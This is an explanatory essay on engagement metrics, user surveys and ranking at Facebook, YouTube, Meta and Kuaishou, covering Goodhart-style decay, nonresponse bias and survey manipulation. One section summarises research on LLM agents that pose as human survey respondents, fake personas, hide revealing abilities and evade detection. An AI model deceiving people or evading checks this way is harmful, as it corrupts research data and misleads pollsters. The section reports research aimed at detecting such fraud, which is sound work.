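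Evidence on users' own opinions is mixed. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had declined. A test against a holdback group that year found that MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. If that is a relative increase, and 200 in every 1,000 users in the holdback group chose the top answer, 201 in every 1,000 would do so with MSI ranking. Other large samples showed little or no significant change in users' satisfaction with the feed, or in whether it showed people who mattered to them.

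Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users under the new ranking with a group it had kept on the old one for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. Ranking changes seldom move such broad measures, so the result cannot rule out a small benefit or a small harm. It is still awkward for Facebook, which had justified the change as good for well-being. The comparison also could not have detected a change in what publishers and politicians posted, because both groups saw those posts.

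Publishers and politicians complained about Facebook's new ranking. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals struggled. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had reason to dislike the new ranking, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously. A November 2018 analysis found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and domains. It did not show that this pattern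 began only in 2018.

Political parties said they had changed what they posted. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices. But few would invent a story in which their own campaigning had become nastier, and the accounts agree across countries.

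Outside measurements are harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months. Its count started from the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain the rise without any change in ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study of local party pages in the United States. Shares of Republican posts grew to double those of Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although Democratic parties posted more often. The shift began towards the end of 2018, long after Facebook announced the change, and the researchers said it was difficult to be sure of the cause. The tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated Facebook news in 2019, but Nieman Lab pointed out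 that this content might have risen without the change.

### The corrections and Facebook's reply

Facebook's staff proposed fixes early, but the company was slow to adopt them. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting the spread of posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In the spring of 2020 Facebook removed the downstream term for posts about politics and health, after tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content.

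Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to go further. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing a broader change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI because of its supposed connection with well-being, but two years later Zuckerberg was using it to decide whether to accept a remedy for the harm it was doing. The narrower repair was also inadequate in practice, according to a Facebook proposal to remove the downstream term for all posts, because the classifier that identified political posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk.

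Staff also adjusted the metric itself. They had already cut the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and the changes planned for October 2020 were to cut it to zero and stop counting deleted and single-character comments. They chose zero over 0.5 after asking the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Cunningham and colleagues quote a blunter internal description from that year: "We take away all weight" based on predicted comments and shares for such posts. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop said they had also modified their ranking for political and health content. Ravi Iyer, who had worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*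 that publishers had said the company's incentives led them to post things they weren't proud of. He wanted platforms to reward better political content, not just show less political content. Facebook had also started adding survey predictions to the feed in 2019.

When the Wall Street Journal published its account in September 2021, the Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it does not address the narrower finding of Facebook's own researchers that parties and publishers were changing their posts to suit the formula. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* also carried a statement that meaningful engagement with friends and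 family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. This defends the goal, but not a formula that gave a stranger's insult nine times the points of a friend's like. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closest to conceding the point when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

### Whether the measure decayed or was poor from the start

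Facebook told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. If so, the company had reweighted engagement and renamed it, and much of the failure was present from the first day. Zuckerberg's goal was well-being, and the research he cited was about contact with people one knows. But the formula counted comments, reactions and reshares whatever their tone, and included reshares by people the viewer had never met. It discounted interactions from strangers, but enough of them could outweigh the discount. With these faults, the metric would have promoted angry arguments even if no publisher had changed its behaviour.

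Optimisation probably also made Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric less accurate over time. If the Polish party's estimate is right, the number of comments on its posts meant something different in 2019 than in 2017, because the party had begun writing posts to provoke them. This is the adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and clickbait makers had done the same to YouTube's clicks. How much it added to the metric's original faults is unknown. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists an internal note on using a survey about individual comments to evaluate changes to MSI. Repeating such a survey every few months would have shown Facebook whether 30-point comments were becoming less meaningful to the people involved.

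The only decline Facebook recorded was in a benefit to itself. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits, and that ranking public content better would do more. Publishers might have made the signal less reliable, or the easy gains might have run out, since a feed can move friends' posts to the top only once.

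## Who answers the surveys, and what do their answers measure?

YouTube and Facebook both tried to correct their engagement metrics by asking users what they thought of individual videos and posts. The answers can mislead even before a ranking system uses them. Most users ignore the question, and those who respond may not be typical or may not mean what the platform assumes.

### How few people answer

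Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, sometimes shows a question at the bottom of the screen while a video plays: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can tap Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain without leaving the video. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on it less than 2% of the time, which is at most about one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a video with 200,000 views would collect about 20 answers, and someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer about once every 100 days. Kuaishou trains its ranking model on these answers, so they affect recommendations for many people who never gave one.

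Rates this low are common online. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019), which describes surveys at LinkedIn, cites average response rates of 0.75% for online surveys and 4.4% for surveys by post. Platforms can't easily get more answers by asking more often, because every question interrupts someone. LinkedIn doesn't email a survey to anyone who has received one in the past 30 days, or the same survey in the past 90.

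A waiting period like this can skew the sample towards light users, because heavy users are selected more often and so are more likely to be in the waiting period at any given time. LinkedIn avoids this by randomly dividing its members into fixed groups and surveying one group a day.

Surveys that follow a particular action have the opposite bias, toward frequent users. If LinkedIn surveyed a random 1% of each day's commenters, with no waiting period between surveys, someone who commented on 20 days in a month would have an 18% chance of being surveyed, against 1% for someone who commented once. Surveys in a video feed have the same bias if the platform picks views at random, because people who watch more see more questions. The results then describe the average video view, which is what a ranking system needs, but they can differ considerably from the average user's opinion.

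Kuaishou also waits to show the survey until a user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that people have seen enough to judge. This leaves out most videos that users swipe past at once. Users probably liked those least, so the share of satisfied answers is likely to be higher than the share of satisfying views.

### Who answers

Nonresponse bias is the error caused when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Of the heavy users, 4% answer and 80% are satisfied. Of the light users, 1% answer and 40% are satisfied.

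| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the question | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Answered and were satisfied | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Were satisfied, whether or not they answered | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

The raw result is 36 out of 50, or 72%, but the true figure is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. The result is too high because heavy users are half of the people surveyed but four-fifths of those who answered. A larger survey with the same response rates would give the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error.

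The usual repair is to weight each answer by the number of people it stands for, which is 1 divided by the response rate. Each heavy user's answer then counts 25 times and each light user's 100 times:

(32 × 25 + 4 × 100) / (40 × 25 + 10 × 100) = 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%.

TikTok adjusts for how likely each user is to answer a survey. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a second model that predicts this probability, and weights each response by 1 divided by it. One of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) used the same method for a survey of Wikipedia's readers, and predicted who would take part from the site's traffic logs.

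Weighting makes the result less precise. In the example, if one light user had answered the opposite way, the estimate would move by 5 percentage points, because each light user who answers represents 100 light users. Weighting also corrects only for differences that the platform can observe. Suppose that 6 of the 400 satisfied light users answer, and 4 of the 600 dissatisfied ones. The light users' response rate is still 1%, so the weights don't change, but 60% of their answers are now favourable. The raw result rises to 76% and the weighted one to 70%, while the true figure is still 60%, and an analyst couldn't detect the error from the response rates.

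Yu and colleagues say that their method resolves response bias, but it does so only if satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same inputs to the model are equally likely to answer. The bias can run in either direction. Duan and colleagues warn that after a redesign, people who dislike the change are more likely to respond, so a new version can look worse than it is. To learn which way the bias runs, a platform would have to get answers from a random sample of the people who ignored the question, for instance by paying them, and compare those answers with the rest.

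Weighting the responses can't correct for people who never receive the survey. Someone who deleted an app because they disliked it won't see a survey inside it, so average satisfaction can rise because unhappy users have left. LinkedIn emails its general satisfaction survey to members who were active at any time in the last 180 days, so it reaches some of those who have left.

### What the question measures

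Even if everyone answered, the result would depend on the wording. Participants in the platform workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A user can enjoy a cruel joke and still think it bad for the world. The first question leaves out the effect on other people, while many users are in no position to judge the second. But answers to the second do seem to measure something that popularity misses. An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, were less often "good for the world" and more often "bad for the world" than average.

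People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* notes that it is a particular problem on sensitive topics such as politics, religion and health. A user might therefore overstate their satisfaction with a documentary and understate their satisfaction with celebrity gossip. One remedy is to ask indirectly. Someone who won't admit that a post made them angry may agree that it would make other people angry. This answer is more candid, but it measures what the user thinks would anger others, and the user can be wrong about that.

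Rating scales also cause problems. Several participants in the workshop said that it is hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is so easy to satisfy that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. If two videos each get 20 answers, split almost equally between 4s and 5s, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.16, so an average of 4.5 is indistinguishable from one of 4.4. In a 2018 survey, YouTube dealt with this bunching by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". This spreads out the favourable answers, but it makes "good" the second-worst option, so a platform can't compare the results with those from an ordinary scale.

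How a company combines the answers can also change the result. LinkedIn's main satisfaction measure, the Net Promoter Score, is based on asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. If everyone answers 9, the score is 100. If half answer 10 and half answer 8, the average is still 9 but the score is 50.

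The timing of a survey determines which experience people report. Kuaishou asks during the video to capture the immediate reaction. Goodrow, the YouTube engineer who stayed up watching *Under Siege 2*, might well have said he was satisfied that night but dissatisfied the next morning. Other platforms ask people at the start of a session how the last one went, which allows time for regret but relies on memory and misses anyone who doesn't come back. Mood can also affect answers. Duan and colleagues note that world events and big product changes can shift results, and LinkedIn surveys some members every day partly so that no single event dominates the results.

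Li and colleagues compared Kuaishou's survey answers with behaviour. Users were less active than their average across all videos on those they marked Dissatisfied, and more active on those they marked Satisfied. This means that people weren't tapping at random, but it can't show that their answers are a better guide to satisfaction than their behaviour, which was the reason for asking. Testing that would require cases where the two disagree, such as videos that people watched to the end but called unsatisfying, and later evidence of which was right. TikTok's claim that the share of "like" answers correlates strongly with daily active users has the same weakness.

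Several platforms at the workshop had tested wordings to find a survey question that correlated with their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues report this claim second-hand, but it is plausible because an internal Facebook document from 2020 describes the question as intended to support models that demote unwanted content.

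Choosing a question this way is defensible if the existing measure is sound, because a question that tracks known falsehoods is probably better than one that doesn't. But Facebook could not cite users' answers as independent support for its misinformation measure. If that measure wrongly penalised some kind of post, Facebook would have tended to choose a question with the same fault. Testing many wordings also leads to the regressional error that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because some of the winning question's correlation is due to luck. Facebook would need to collect new answers to find out how much.

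### Random questions and open buttons

When rating is voluntary, people usually rate songs they like or dislike and seldom rate songs they feel neutral about, according to *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023). Asking about a randomly chosen song also reaches listeners who feel neutral about it, though they can still ignore the question.

Random questions should also be somewhat harder to manipulate, but the advantage is limited. A video might have a million ordinary views and 10,000 views from accounts that a campaign controls. With Kuaishou's upper figures, ordinary viewers would see the question 5,000 times and answer it 100 times. The campaign's accounts would see it 50 times and answer it every time, so they would supply a third of the answers from 1% of the views. If 2% of ordinary viewers and all of the campaign's accounts pressed a like button, the campaign would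 also supply a third of the likes. Asking at random doesn't reduce the campaign's share in this example, because so few ordinary viewers answer.

The campaign can't choose which video its accounts are surveyed about. Anyone with a link can like a particular post, but a survey in the feed appears only when the system shows an account that video and happens to ask about it. The campaign needs about 200 views to get each answer, and a limit on questions per account would make answers even harder to get.

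Weighting for nonresponse also defends against the campaign. If the platform knows that ordinary viewers answer 2% of the time and the campaign's accounts always answer, it counts each ordinary answer 50 times and each campaign answer once. The campaign's share of the weighted answers then falls from a third to 1%, the same as its share of views. TikTok's model could probably recognise such accounts, because its inputs include the number of surveys each account has submitted. The campaign could ignore most of the questions to avoid this, but it would then need far more accounts to have the same effect.

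### AI systems that answer surveys

A newer problem for surveys outside the platforms is that AI programs can now answer them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys on its own, using a commercial AI model and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey it receives an invented age, income, education and home state, and it keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones. In 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch careless respondents, it made 10 mistakes. It also hid abilities that would have given it away, declining in 97.7% of cases when a question called for something few people can do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

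Westwood then calculated how many such respondents would be needed to distort an opinion poll. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Each completed survey cost about 5 cents to produce, so people who only wanted the fee, typically around $1.50, could also profit from fraud.

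The study shows what such a program can do but not how often anyone uses one. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without the part of the program that imitates typing and mouse movements, so the pass rate covers only the content of the answers. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than lasting for months on a panel whose operator checks identities, devices and past behaviour. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected their reply. One of the group works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound, and Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected.

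Two studies in 2026 tried to measure how common AI respondents are. One, a preprint funded by Prolific and covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), found suspect text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers attributed the suspect answers to old-fashioned scripts because the answers were very poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

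Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and used a better control group. Of the 211 people in that group, who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On seven online platforms the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the control group, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The other five fell between about 9% and 20%. People who look up answers or paste in text can also fail the tests, so these figures are not direct counts of AI respondents.

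Respondents on Mechanical Turk rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the control group did, averaging 2.33 against 0.86. After Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The most effective test looked at how respondents typed, which Westwood had left out of his trials. Zhang and colleagues caught every agent that ran on its own, including six that outside experts had designed to avoid detection without seeing the survey. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that they never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1, so they considered it no threat. That reasoning applies to people who want the fee, but for someone who wants to change a result, 52 answers at that price would cost about $324, plus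 the cost of getting the accounts.

Surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed to AI-generated answers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey that opened in September 2025 and received 32 responses in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the research team suspected that AI had produced most of them. Panels that check identities are safer, though their members may use chatbots for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question.

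One-tap questions in a feed face a different danger. A simple script can tap Satisfied, so AI's ability to write convincing answers adds little, and the platform doesn't pay people to respond. But a tap leaves no typing to inspect, so the platform has to judge the account from its history. AI could weaken that defence by running accounts that watch, pause and comment like ordinary users. Those fake accounts would distort clicks and watch time as well as the survey.

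The greater risk is to the held-out measures that outsiders might use to check a platform, such as the surveys of regret that the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends. A researcher would probably run these on a commercial panel, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the suspect responses. Westwood thinks surveys that contact people by random telephone dialling or from a list of postal addresses are likely to be immune, because a program can't volunteer for them. They would suit an outside check on regret if enough of the people they contact use the platform.

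## Does ranking by predicted survey answers hold up in use?

Even a survey with a sensible question, a fair sample and a correction for who replied covers only a tiny share of the items a platform could show, so the platform has to rank the rest by predicted answers. Published tests suggest that this works at first. When Meta and Kuaishou ranked videos partly by predicted answers, the real answers improved. It is much less clear whether the improvement lasts, because the tests with a stated length ran for about two weeks at most.

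### From a few answers to a ranking

To rank by predicted survey answers, a platform picks a small random sample of views and asks each viewer one question. Engineers train a survey model to predict the answers from what the platform knows about the user and the video. Whenever someone opens the app, the model predicts how that person would answer for each candidate video. The ranking system then multiplies the prediction by a weight and adds it to the value function, along with predicted clicks and watch time.

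The predictions are weak. One platform at the 2024 workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people give, though some do better. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Part of the error comes from the answers themselves, because a single tap is a noisy record of what someone thinks. Weak predictions can still help. If predictions and answers followed normal distributions, the 1% of videos with the highest predictions would get answers about half a standard deviation above average. With perfect predictions, the answers would be 2.7 standard deviations above average, so the platform would get about a fifth of the possible gain.

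Sorting also favours videos whose predictions are too high, which does the most harm when the errors for a whole category run in the same direction. Several platforms at the workshop said that the same survey model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers would call 60% of videos in each of these categories worth their time, but the model predicts 60% for cat videos and 70% for political ones, perhaps because the political ones draw more comments. If this prediction alone decided the order, every political video would rank above every cat video, although viewers value them equally.

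Retraining on new answers corrects some of these errors but not others. Videos that the model overrates get many views, so some disappointed viewers will report it in the survey. Videos that it underrates get few views. At Kuaishou's rate of at most one answer per 10,000 views, a video that gets only 2,000 views has less than a 20% chance of receiving any answer, so the error may never be corrected.

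### What the platforms report

YouTube and Facebook used models that predict survey answers years before the recent papers. Zhao and colleagues described in 2019 how YouTube predicts survey responses with a neural network and uses the predictions in ranking. Facebook wrote in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) that it used survey answers to predict which friends each person most wanted to hear from, and ranked those friends' posts higher. It planned to keep surveying people because those friends might be different in a year or even a few months.

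In a 15-day test in 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. The survey model had learned to predict people's answers, not to detect falsehoods, so the drop suggests that the answers carried some information about quality.

In January 2026 Meta described a newer system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for nonresponse, reduce each one to a yes or a no, and use them to train a small model called the User True Interest Survey model. Meta modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and moves down those with a low one. It also uses the predictions earlier, to choose which videos to consider.

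Meta compared the model with its previous rule of thumb for inferring interests. Accuracy, the share of guesses that were right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of videos labelled as matches that viewers agreed were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of true matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Both sets of figures imply that viewers called about 39% of the surveyed videos a match.

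| Of 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches, according to viewers | 393 | 393 |
| Labelled as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Labelled as matches, and viewers agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Labelled as matches, but viewers disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Matches that the method missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rule was poor from the start. Labelling every video a non-match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it picks out still don't interest the viewer.

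In an online test on more than 10 million users, the new ranking raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%. If the 5.4% is a relative rise and 39% of views earned a high rating before, about 41% did afterwards. Total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention improved too, but doesn't say by how much or how long the test ran. The better ratings show that errors in the model didn't cancel the whole gain. But the ratings come from the same survey question Meta trained the model on, so they can't show whether a high rating still meant as much as before.

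*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested a different survey question. The researchers asked viewers after a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected about 64,000 answers in 18 countries, and similar numbers for two other questions: whether the video was worth the viewer's time, and how well it matched their interests. They then predicted which viewers would come back the next day, using 28 days of past behaviour and that day's activity. Adding the answer about returning raised the prediction's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

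To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues predict the probability p that a viewer would give a favourable answer and change a video's score only when p is high or low:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

The fixed bonus is a useful precaution, whether or not the designers intended it. A video with a prediction of 0.99 gets the same bonus as one at 0.77, so creators gain nothing by pushing a prediction to the extreme, where a model is most likely to be wrong.

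In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to nothing. Complaints changed more, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" feedback down 2.6%. The paper lists no survey answers among its significant changes, so it isn't clear whether people who got the new ranking said they were more likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any long-term value to users.

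At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues train the ranking model itself to put videos marked Satisfied above videos marked Dissatisfied, rather than adding a term to a formula. Because clicks and watch times would swamp the few survey answers, a separate branch of the model learns from the answers alone. The main model then learns to agree with that branch through a technique that developers also use to train chatbots on human preferences. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the app and 0.53% in another, while Dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13% respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent and sharing by about 2%.

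A second Kuaishou paper, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, July 2026), studies the gap between behaviour and satisfaction. It calls this gap "satisfaction label bias", which is easy to misread as a bias in the survey answers. Kuaishou's model scores videos using eight predicted behaviours, such as watching to the end, liking and sharing, which often conflict. Shao and colleagues have the model attach an uncertainty to each score, and this tends to be high when the behaviours conflict. Across 3 million samples, the uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the mismatch between rankings implied by behaviour and those implied by survey answers. Training gives more weight to the uncertain cases.

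Engineers can use this to find where behaviour is a bad guide without asking more survey questions. It can't show whether the survey answers are reliable, because Shao and colleagues treat them as approximately true. They reported gains in retention, watch time and likes from seven-day online tests, which did not include survey answers.

### Experiments by outsiders

The platforms mostly judged survey ranking by their own figures. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined what else survey ranking would change. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see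 tweets like each one. They rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by these answers. Each tweet scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and the new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Because the simulation used people's own answers instead of predictions, it shows what survey ranking would do if the model predicted every answer correctly. The tweets in the new feed were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in the engagement-based feed.

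Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those after reading the engagement-based feed. Many people wanted to see fewer tweets from opponents and said so, without anyone gaming the answers. The question was therefore a poor measure of the feed's effect on political division from the start.

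A small change to the ranking removed much of the problem. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, and the original simulation broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to the other side, the feed showed far less hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

It is unclear how far the side effect would carry over to a real feed. The simulation chose from about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. Agan and colleagues, whom Milli and colleagues cite, found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group.

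Another approach is to ask people what they want before ranking anything. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants specified their own feeds, either through an interview or by hand. The interview feeds had about a quarter less disliked content and over 10% more approved content than the baseline. Participants showed no significant preference for the hand-specified feeds over the baseline. They rated the posts just after saying what they wanted, so the experiment can't show whether they would still approve weeks later.

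The most ambitious outside experiment would have changed Facebook's live feed. Stray and Hadfield announced it in a 2023 article that also appeared in WIRED as *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*. Over three months, they planned to repeatedly ask consenting, paid users about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends and getting useful advice. They would model how the answers depended on the content of each person's feed, then repeat the experiment with a feed chosen to produce the best answers.

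Comparing the answers in the second run with the model's predictions would have directly tested whether the two still matched once the predictions were used as a target, at least on the users' side. The academics had secured terms that let Meta delay publication only over legitimate privacy or confidentiality concerns, and that left them free to explain publicly if the project stopped. The trial was due to start later in 2023, but no results appear to be public.

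The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a separate project, tested several alternative ranking algorithms. Its paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports a change of only 0.03 standard deviations in the main outcome and no detectable effect on any of the in-feed surveys. Evidently, a ranking change can have a small effect on attitudes that in-feed surveys don't detect.

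### Can a survey turn back into an engagement measure?

Companies tend to keep survey questions that agree with figures they already trust. Kuaishou supported its question by showing that the answers matched behaviour. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others did not, depending partly on how the question was worded. A company that kept only the questions that correlated with retention would end up measuring whether people come back.

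*Retentive Relevance* applies the test openly, and by its standard "worth your time" is the weaker question, although it is closer to what critics of engagement wanted. Whether something was worth a person's time and whether they will return for more can easily have different answers. A video on how to fix a dripping tap may be worth someone's time and give them no reason to open the app tomorrow. Someone who can't stop scrolling late at night could truthfully say they are very likely to return for more, and the ranking would then show them more.

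The answers may also reflect the user more than the video. The retention test compares users, but a ranking system has to compare videos for a single user. Someone who likes the app may answer "very likely" after almost any video, which helps predict whether they will return but not which video they should see. Bakhshi and colleagues controlled for past activity, which reduces this problem, but "very likely" was most informative for people with little recorded history, for whom that control is weakest.

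Survey models can also drift back to engagement because of their inputs. Both Meta systems predict the survey answer from existing predictions of likes, shares and other actions. Bakhshi and colleagues found that real answers shared little information with engagement signals, which was one of their main arguments for using surveys. A model that relies largely on those signals can predict only the part of the answer they reveal. In practice, the survey mostly changes how much each predicted action counts. That is still a better way to set weights than Facebook's method for MSI, which was based on which interactions kept people posting.

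Some evidence suggests that using survey answers does make rankings follow engagement less closely. Shao and colleagues compared Kuaishou's survey-trained model with an earlier one trained on behaviour alone, scoring how well each model's order agreed with eight kinds of behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The survey-trained model agreed less with seven of the eight, including watch time, where it scored 0.598 against the earlier model's 0.667. The falls in reported content at Meta and in misinformation at Facebook also support this, since engagement ranking has often promoted such material.

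Still, every recent deployment described here raised engagement, including the two that reported better survey answers. Satisfied people may use an app more, or companies may launch and write papers about only the changes that don't reduce engagement. The most convincing evidence would be a survey term that made users happier while they spent less time on the app, but no platform appears to have published such a result.

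### What short trials leave out

The recent tests are alike in how little time they cover.

| System | Test | Change in survey answers | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Reels | Over 10 million users, length not given | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Reported as improved, no figure |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.030% |
| Li and colleagues | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | Satisfied +0.53% to +0.93%, Dissatisfied −0.65% to −1.13% | About +0.04% |
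| Shao and colleagues | 7 days, 5% of traffic for each of two tests | Not reported | +0.009% to +0.015% |

Creators have almost no reason to respond during tests like these. Suppose that, among users in the test, a new ranking gives a certain kind of video 10% more views. If the test covers 5% of traffic, a creator who makes these videos gets only 0.5% more views in total, which nobody would notice. When the platform launches the ranking for everyone, views rise by 10%, and creators who study their figures will start to ask why.

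The best way for creators to respond would depend on the survey question. If a platform rewards videos that leave people expecting to return, a creator can split one story into ten parts and end each at a moment of suspense. Viewers would honestly say that they were likely to come back, although ten fragments may be worse than one complete video. If the question were about interests, creators might choose narrower topics and announce them in the first few seconds. Some of that would help viewers, so creators who adapt to the ranking are not necessarily gaming it.

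Short tests can also make survey ranking look worse than it is. When Facebook removed its quality terms and when YouTube demoted tabloid videos, the lower-quality feed did better in the first weeks, but the result reversed in later months. If survey answers identify the same kind of quality, some of their benefit to retention would appear only after a one- or two-week test had ended. The tiny retention gains in the table are therefore a poor guide to the long-run effect, which could be larger or smaller.

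Platforms have some protection against decay because they keep collecting survey answers. Meta says it receives thousands a day for Reels. Engineers can use new answers to correct a model whose predictions have become outdated. But if creators learn to get good answers without making better videos, the new answers will teach the model to promote their videos.

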